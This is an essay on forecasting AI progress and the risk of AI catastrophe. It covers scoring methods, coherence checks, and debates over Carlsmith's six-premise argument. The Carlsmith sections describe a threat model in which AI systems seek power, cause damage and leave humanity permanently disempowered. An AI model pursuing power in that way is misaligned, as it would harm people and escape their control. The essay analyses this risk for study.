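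Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated scores by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skills and by about 13 on a test of using a computer. Benchmark results come out often, which makes this part of the subject a fairly kind learning environment, and people do seem to learn from it. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups on the expert panel raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by about twice as much as the other group.

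### A prize question that good habits got wrong

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous mathematics questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time the panel made its forecasts in August and September 2025. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

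LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on these forecasts, summarises the forecasters' reasons. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Others argued that the rest needed deep new ideas, which language models could not produce. People with high forecasts mostly ignored the historical rate or said that it no longer applied because of AI. They often relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Later reports identified it as a question about fluid flow.

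A rater looking for the habits that went with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project would probably have preferred the low forecasts, because they used a comparison class. But the high forecasters had a better idea of what AI would soon be able to do. They were also partly lucky, since the proof was of a different problem and came from a different company.

Careful reasoning could also lead to a high forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains his forecast of 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median. He considered how long the math problems had gone unsolved, how he might turn out to be wrong, and whether DeepMind's chief was credible. These habits were useful, but he could not use them to determine how much a century of failed human attempts should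 lower his forecast for AI.

Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and will almost certainly score well on that question. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a proof is published before recognising it, so it can't recognise one until late 2028. Someone who gave 50% for 2027 because they foresaw a proof in 2026 will get a Brier score of 0.25, against Mayland's 0.0004. Scoring well on this question depends on reading the prize rules, which is a real forecasting skill but has little to do with understanding AI.

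### What a shared underestimate shows

Superforecasters entered the 2022 tournament with the best records and gave the lowest probabilities to what AI then achieved. This is a good reason not to rely on past scores on other subjects when judging forecasts about AI.

However, the order in which questions resolve exaggerates the problem. A forecast that AI will not win an Olympiad gold medal before 2035 can be proved wrong as early as 2025, but the opposite forecast can't be proved wrong until 2035. Early results on questions of this kind therefore tend to count against people who expected slow progress. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this bias, but both groups' forecasts were too low on those as well.

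The superforecasters' underestimation of AI progress doesn't show that they were also wrong about extinction. Their 0.38% estimate depended on how capable they expected AI to become, what they thought capable AI would do, and how well they thought people would control it. The resolved questions tested only the first. Underestimating AI also means underestimating its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links rapid progress to a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

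Faster progress should still raise a forecast of catastrophe if the forecaster thinks that speed makes AI more dangerous, and the expert panel does think so. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, on the grounds that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Treat those medians as one person's beliefs, and ignore the scenarios in between. If p is her probability of rapid progress, her overall risk is

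2% × (1 − p) + 10% × p.

If the experts put the risk at 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it, raising the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% raises the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. The 20% and 60% are only illustrations. Murphy and colleagues report a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Nobody can score the 10% and 2% estimates either, so the calculation shows what the experts' beliefs imply, not how dangerous rapid progress is.

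The superforecasters' answers suggest that only part of their disagreement with the AI experts is about how fast AI will progress. In a follow-up survey, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.2%, rising to about 1% if AI that matches or transforms human work arrives by 2070. Even if the events of 2026 convinced them that such AI was certain to arrive by then, they would still be well below the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the gap is about what happens once such systems exist, which none of the four resolved AI benchmarks measured.

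## Scores that need no outcome

Organisers can score forecasts of extinction without waiting for an outcome. They can reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, or check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize shrinks as the squared distance between her prediction and that median grows.

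Suppose the five members of the other team put a risk at 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%. Their median is 5%. A forecaster who wrote 8% is 3 points away and gets a penalty of 9, the square of that distance, while one who wrote 20% is 15 points away and gets a penalty of 225.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecast can encourage them to look for the truth. If a forecaster expects the other team to try to get the right answer, her best guess at their forecast is her own best guess at the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating.

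Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. In an example from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Writing 0 takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If two of them write 0, the third loses the prize by writing anything else, so agreeing on 0 is as stable as agreeing on 500 million. The proposed remedy is to include someone who the others know will always do the modelling. Then 500 million is the only stable answer, provided that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

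That condition failed for AI risk in the 2022 tournament. Someone paid to match the superforecasters should write about 0.38%, and someone paid to match the experts should write about 3%, whatever she believes, so the answer depends largely on which panel the organiser chooses.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence the other team lacks. The paper replies that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the whole team will miss it only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. But very few people see an AI company's unpublished safety tests. If each person has a 0.1% chance of knowing the results, a team of 50 will miss them 95% of the time.

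### How accurate the forecasts were

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw in which accuracy did not matter. Everyone gave a best guess and a range around it. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average of the prize-draw group, so lower numbers are better.

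| Group | Best guesses | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate in their best guesses as people who tried to be accurate, and clearly more accurate than people in the prize draw. On the full range, they got about two-thirds of the benefit, and the shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

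This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder than no scoring does. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the group was predicting the forecasts of people who would be scored against real outcomes. On extinction, each panel's forecasts could be scored only against those of another panel.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 different policies, and each person's bonus depended on matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast with no change of policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards,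 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though they said the difference was small.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for survey questions whose answers nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, define the score of an answer as

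log (actual share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted.

For example, suppose a researcher asks 100 forecasters whether AI is more than 1% likely to cause human extinction by 2100. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

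| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 28.9% | 0.33 |
| No | 60% | 66.3% | −0.10 |

"Yes" gets the higher score although most people said no. A rule that rewarded the most popular answer would tempt anyone who felt outnumbered to lie. The serum avoids this because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who would honestly say yes expects 50% to agree and knows that people who would say no expect fewer, so she thinks the group will underestimate "yes". Someone who would honestly say no expects 80% to agree and thinks the group will underestimate "no", so both expect to score best by answering honestly.

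Weaver and Prelec tested this by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People who could win money for a high serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many of the real ones. This was true even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, so that people with the same opinion make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec concede that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions. Lehmann (2024), who reviews such methods, suggests that simpler ones may be easier to test and use. Even if the serum works perfectly, it rewards people for saying what they believe, and an honest belief about extinction can still be wrong.

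### Peer prediction and surrogate scores

Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum are forms of peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's. In the original version, the organiser must know in advance how closely people's information is related, for example how likely one diner is to have disliked a restaurant if another did. The truth serum avoids this by asking respondents for predictions. The 2026 paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to AI. In its tests, larger versions of the language model Llama scored higher across 85 subjects, and scores tended to rise with accuracy.

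Surrogate scores use other people's forecasts to construct a stand-in for the outcome, and then correct for how often the stand-in is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time, whichever way the event turns out. A forecaster who says 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome. If the stand-in is "yes", her corrected score is

(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ −0.04.

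If the stand-in is "no", the same calculation gives 0.62. When the event really happens, the stand-in is "yes" 80% of the time, so her average score is 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.09, as it should be. This works only if the organiser can estimate the error rate from many similar questions, and no such set exists for estimating how often a crowd is wrong about human extinction.

A simpler approach is to measure how close each person's forecasts are to the crowd's. Himmelstein and colleagues used similarity to peers to identify talented forecasters before any events had resolved. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that such scores avoid the luck in individual outcomes. The scores depend on the crowd being more accurate than most of its members, as it often is on ordinary questions.

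### Scoring questions and explanations

In their 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock extend reciprocal scoring from forecasts to the arguments around them. Teams would suggest short-range questions that bear on a long-range risk, and other skilled forecasters would give the probability of the risk for each possible answer. A question earns a high evidence ratio if its answer would change people's forecasts a lot and leave them in closer agreement:

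evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts / average spread of the forecasts.

The proposal illustrates this with a question about whether AI will exceed a certain score on a programming test by 2030. The forecast probability that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI exceeds that score and 10% if it doesn't. If the individual forecasts had standard deviations of 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second, the ratio would be 35/15, or about 2.3. For a question about whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, the growth forecast is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

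This would be a useful way to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change at least one side's view. But it measures what people think an answer would show. If everyone wrongly believed that a programming test was strong evidence about economic growth, a question about that test would still score well.

Teams would earn points for an explanation when it led other forecasters to more accurate probabilities. If a forecaster moves from 30% to 50% after reading it and the event happens, her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation earns 0.24. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, but it needs an outcome. An explanation of a forecast for 2100 could earn credit only for changing people's minds, or for helping them with other questions that resolve sooner.

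Finally, teams would predict each other's estimates of how much a policy would reduce a risk. A policy's score is the probability of the catastrophe without it minus the probability with it, and only one of those situations will occur.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these scores is that a group whose members share an error will score well. Two teams can predict each other almost perfectly and both be far from the truth. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring excludes this problem by assuming that each forecaster receives independent information that is right on average.

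Suppose, for example, that one participant in the 2022 tournament had said 50% on the question about an Olympiad gold medal, when the superforecasters had said 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the superforecasters' median | Brier score once AI won |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Reciprocal scoring would have ranked these forecasts in exactly the wrong order. Using the experts as the panel would still have put 50% last.

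Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement "may reflect shared misconceptions". They recommend recruiting panels with good track records, mixing in questions that resolve soon, and trusting the scores only where evidence shows they reduce noise or bias or predict real events. They also argue that people become more careful when they know they will get a score within days. The experiment with prize draws supports this last point.

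These replies justify using reciprocal scores to discourage careless forecasts, but they give less support for using the scores to decide who is right about AI. A panel that makes few shared errors on elections and oil prices can still share one about AI, as the superforecasters did. Reciprocal scoring also gives its largest penalty to a dissenter with better evidence, unless she can expect the other team to find the same evidence.

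### Probabilities that must fit together

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability, which is called coherence. They do not reward agreement with anyone else. The chances that an event will and will not happen must sum to 100%. The risk of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the risk by 2100, because extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens.

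The two examples in the 2022 proposal break these rules when taken together. The forecast about the programming test gives AI a 50% chance of exceeding the score. The probability of growth above 15% is therefore

0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10% = 27.5%.

The forecast about the Red Sox puts the same event at 15%. These numbers were only illustrations, but if one person offered bets at both, a bettor could charge her 27.5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if growth exceeds 15%, then buy an identical ticket from her for 15 cents. The payouts on the two tickets would cancel out whether or not growth exceeded 15%, so the bettor would keep 12.5 cents. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that is sure to win. A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

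The size of the guaranteed profit measures how incoherent a set of forecasts is, and calculating it requires no outcome. But the profit does not show whether 27.5% or 15% is the better forecast, or whether both are bad.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Recent tests of language models have found that the more coherent ones usually forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks, with each question in a separate session. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. When FutureSearch tested nine AI forecasting agents, the correlation was 0.85, and the most consistent agent was also the most accurate.

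Some consistency checks are more informative than others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules to a range of models on two sets of questions. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities, which links two events, correlated .92 with Brier scores on one set and .71 on the other. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%, the correlations were .60 and −.36, so on the second set the models that broke this rule more were, if anything, more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two consistency measures, so those measures can't do much to rank them.

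The results for people are similar but less clear. In three forecasting tournaments, forecasters who did better on a test of probability rules were also more accurate. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) suggest that coherence can indicate knowledge as well as directly improve accuracy. They also found that giving more weight to coherent people's answers sometimes made a group's forecast worse.

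A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters may only mean that capable forecasters are good at both. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system targeted, but not reliably more accurate. The researchers also note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question will pass several of the consistency checks.

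In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They trained a second model to reconcile an AI forecaster's answers to groups of related questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
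| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to fix the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. When the trained model had no access to the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so the written reasons contained useful information that the probabilities did not. However, the model had learned to use those reasons partly from questions with known outcomes, and nobody could train it that way on questions about extinction.

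Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the answers are known, researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years as well as over a few months.

### Two consistent answers

Consistency checks can still catch mistakes in forecasts of extinction. Medians from different questions need not be consistent with each other, so imagine one person who holds both of the superforecasters' median views from the follow-up survey, a 0.2% risk overall and a 1% risk if AI that matches or transforms human work arrives by 2070. She can give such AI at most a 20% chance of arriving by 2070, because 20% of 1% is 0.2%. If the events of 2026 persuade her that the chance is 60%, she must either raise her overall estimate to at least 0.6% or lower her estimate of the risk if such AI arrives.

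Now suppose she raises her estimate of the overall risk to 0.6%, and a second forecaster disagrees with her only about how dangerous such AI would be. For simplicity, assume both think AI poses no extinction risk unless it reaches that level by 2070.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI arrives by 2070 | 60% | 60% |
| Extinction by 2100 if it arrives | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction by 2100 if it does not | 0% | 0% |
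| Extinction by 2100 overall | 0.6% | 3% |

Both sets are coherent, so no Dutch book exists against either. The rules of probability determine the bottom row once the others are filled in, but they allow any number from 0% to 100% in the second row. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. She is almost sure to be wrong, but her probabilities are coherent. To choose between 1% and 5%, someone has to assess the evidence about what very capable AI would do and how well people could control it.

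## How far a judgement of the reasoning should move a probability

A reader who finds an argument about AI risk convincing shouldn't simply adopt its figure, because even careful reasoning can contain a mistake that she has missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

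P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The overall risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is unsound, weighted by the probability of each case. An expert's calculation gives only the first of these risks. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

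The formula works in both directions, as two invented readers of arguments about AI show.

| | Reader of a reassuring argument | Reader of an alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 0.1% | 95% |
| Chance that it is sound | 90% | 30% |
| Risk if it is unsound | 5% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 0.59% | 29.9% |

The first reader is nearly convinced, but her overall risk estimate is still six times the argument's figure. The second thinks the argument she read is probably wrong, and still ends up at 30%. They have to be different people because one person can't hold both overall estimates. One person also couldn't give both arguments these chances of being sound, since the chances add up to 120% and two arguments with such different conclusions can't both be sound.

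In the reassuring case, the fallback figure, which is the risk if the argument is unsound, accounts for 0.5 of the 0.59 percentage points of overall risk. With a fallback of 0.5% instead of 5%, the overall risk would be 0.14%, and with a fallback of 20% it would be 2.1%. In the alarming case, the chance that the argument is sound matters more. Cutting it from 30% to 10% lowers the overall risk to 11%.

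Suppose a favourable verdict from an expert rater tripled the odds that an argument is sound, roughly as an expert's preference did on the puzzles with known answers. The reassuring argument would then be 96% likely to be sound, and the overall risk would fall from 0.59% to 0.28%. The alarming argument would be 56% likely to be sound, and the overall risk would rise from 30% to 54%. Each extra percentage point of confidence in an argument moves the overall risk by a hundredth of the gap between the argument's figure and the fallback, so the quality of the argument makes no difference if the two are equal.

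### Where the fallback figure comes from

An audit can help estimate the chance that an argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of a gap in the theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was two to four times as large as they had predicted.

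Longer calculations have more chances of error. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to show that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk being bounded. The analysis did contain a flaw, which two researchers noticed only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, so the conclusion held even though the argument was unsound.

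Checking an argument for mistakes does not establish the fallback, which is the probability to use if the argument fails. Finding a mistake in a proof that AI is safe shows that the proof fails, but not how dangerous AI is. Ord and colleagues call the fallback the hardest term to estimate.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider with three arguments, the second and third covering cases in which the earlier ones failed. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that one that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which was unlikely, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If the first reader finds a second reassuring argument, which puts the risk at 0.2% and is 80% likely to be sound even if the first one fails, and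 she keeps 5% for the case in which both fail, her fallback becomes 1.16% and her overall risk 0.21%. But if both arguments depend on, say, AI progressing slowly, they may fail together and the second one adds little.

The formula can also count the same doubt twice. It applies to the probability an argument produces, but a forecaster's considered probability may already allow for the chance that she has reasoned badly. If the superforecasters had already adjusted towards a fallback to reach their 0.38%, adjusting it again would be a mistake.

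### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on an argument for AI catastrophe. It considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The worry is that such systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities together. The last two columns show what happens if every probability is ten percentage points lower or higher.

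| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten lower | Ten higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
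| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

(The sixth premise can't rise by ten points without passing 100%.)

The highest total is about eight times the lowest, which is roughly the ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction in the 2022 tournament. Two people could therefore differ by that much if one was a little more worried at every step. A careful reader can check the multiplication but will struggle to tell whether the probability of the third premise should be 30%, 40% or 50%.

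When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The revised report keeps the original figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell from it which of them had changed.

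The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if at least one of the six premises is false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith thought these other routes might add a percentage point or two. If the fallback figure, the chance that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe when at least one premise is false, were 5%, the total would be 9.9%, nearly double the product.

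### The dispute over long chains

Splitting an argument into steps can make a conclusion look too likely or too unlikely. A reader who finds each of six premises 80% likely may think the conclusion is probably true, but the chance that all six hold is 26%. If she also overrates each premise a little, the errors compound.

The opposite worry is more common among people who expect AI to be dangerous. The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

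Yudkowsky lists three mistakes that make the result too low when people multiply the probabilities of successive stages. They fail to imagine how much their views would change if the early stages had happened, they overlook other possible ways to reach the outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The first mistake can change the answer a lot. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world where each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening or in one where each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six figures gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the first kind of world, so the second step is 82% likely. If each step in turn happens, the third is 89% likely and the rest about 90%. Multiplying these figures by the first step's 50% gives 27%, the correct probability that all six happen, which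 is 17 times larger than 1.6%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies this criticism to the report. He argues that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each premise will end up near 1.6% (1 in 64) with six premises and near 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates were 77% with a three-premise version and 69% with all six premises.

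Soares suggests arguing for survival in steps too. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that people could surely survive without all three, so this product is too low for the same kind of reason. The example still shows that the answer can depend on which side has to prove a chain of claims.

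Carlsmith had himself tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also argues that some claims require several things to happen, and that stating such a claim as a single event hides this. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be split into separate steps.

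Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method more broadly. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance of being revived after cryonic freezing as a bad example, but Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He points out that businesses get good results by estimating separately how many customers will pass each stage on the way to a purchase. However, those estimates are easy to correct because new customers arrive every day.

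Listing alternative routes creates the reverse problem, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten separate routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance and a forecaster gives each 3%, her total will be 30% instead of 10%. The unpacking effect makes this a realistic mistake. Neither side offers more than a few examples, so a reader shouldn't lower or raise an estimate merely because it has many steps. The reader can ask whether the estimate's author considered other routes, and whether the author set each later probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

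### What reviewers and superforecasters thought

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the comments of philosophers, AI researchers and others whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the argument. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were at 2% or below. Some of this spread may come from reviewers reading the premises differently, since Open Philanthropy asked only for rough probabilities of loosely defined claims (*Alignment report reviewer questions*).

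People could also agree on the total while disagreeing about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave the first premise only 10% but thought that trillion-dollar damage was 95% likely if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer gave the first premise 90% and the damage premise 10%. If the rapid progress of 2026 persuaded both that the first premise was 95% likely, and they changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to 16%, while the anonymous reviewer's would stay at about 2%. No one could have predicted this from the totals alone, which is a good reason to ask for the individual probabilities even if their product is unreliable.

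Open Philanthropy also arranged a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, to review the argument. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' median answers with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
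| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises gives 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, the product is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would stop dangerous systems before they did great harm, and about how bad it would be if they didn't.

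The sixth premise is partly a question of values, as Carlsmith notes. Someone who thinks a future run by AI systems could still be good may reject it without disputing any prediction. A record of accurate election forecasts is little reason to defer to a person on whether such a future could be good. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for this premise, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

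When the superforecasters directly estimated the chance that all six premises are true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but each could have another explanation. The product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, and an overall estimate may include routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

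Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters, because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on a long-range question. He acknowledged that good forecasters may be better mainly because they judge how much weight each consideration deserves, and that their written arguments may not show this skill.

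### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from a guess about what is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two other numbers alongside the probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, and the gap between belief and plausibility is called ignorance.

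In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could all have stars too. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

The two readers from the start of this section can both follow Lohn in reporting their views. Each multiplies the argument's figures by the chance that the argument is sound, and counts the remaining probability as ignorance.

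| | Reassuring argument | Alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | 0.09% | 28.5% |
| Evidence against | 89.91% | 1.5% |
| Ignorance | 10% | 70% |
| Plausibility | 10.09% | 98.5% |

These figures include everything that can be learned from auditing the argument, but not the fallback. The overall risks of 0.59% and 29.9% lie inside the two ranges, at positions that depend on the fallbacks.

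Lohn also gives a formula for turning belief back into a probability, which divides the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it. Here it returns the arguments' original figures, 0.1% and 95%, so doubts about the arguments don't change the result. The formula assumes that the unknown would divide in the same proportions as the known. That may be reasonable for the hidden sides of a die, but if an argument is unsound, its figure is a poor guide to the event's probability.

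The proposal is more useful for finding out what people mean by a probability. A forecaster who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 25%, or she might have almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn shows that two groups could put the risk at 0.1% and 25% while having the same belief in catastrophe, if the first group had much more evidence against it. To tell such cases apart, Lohn would have policymakers ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

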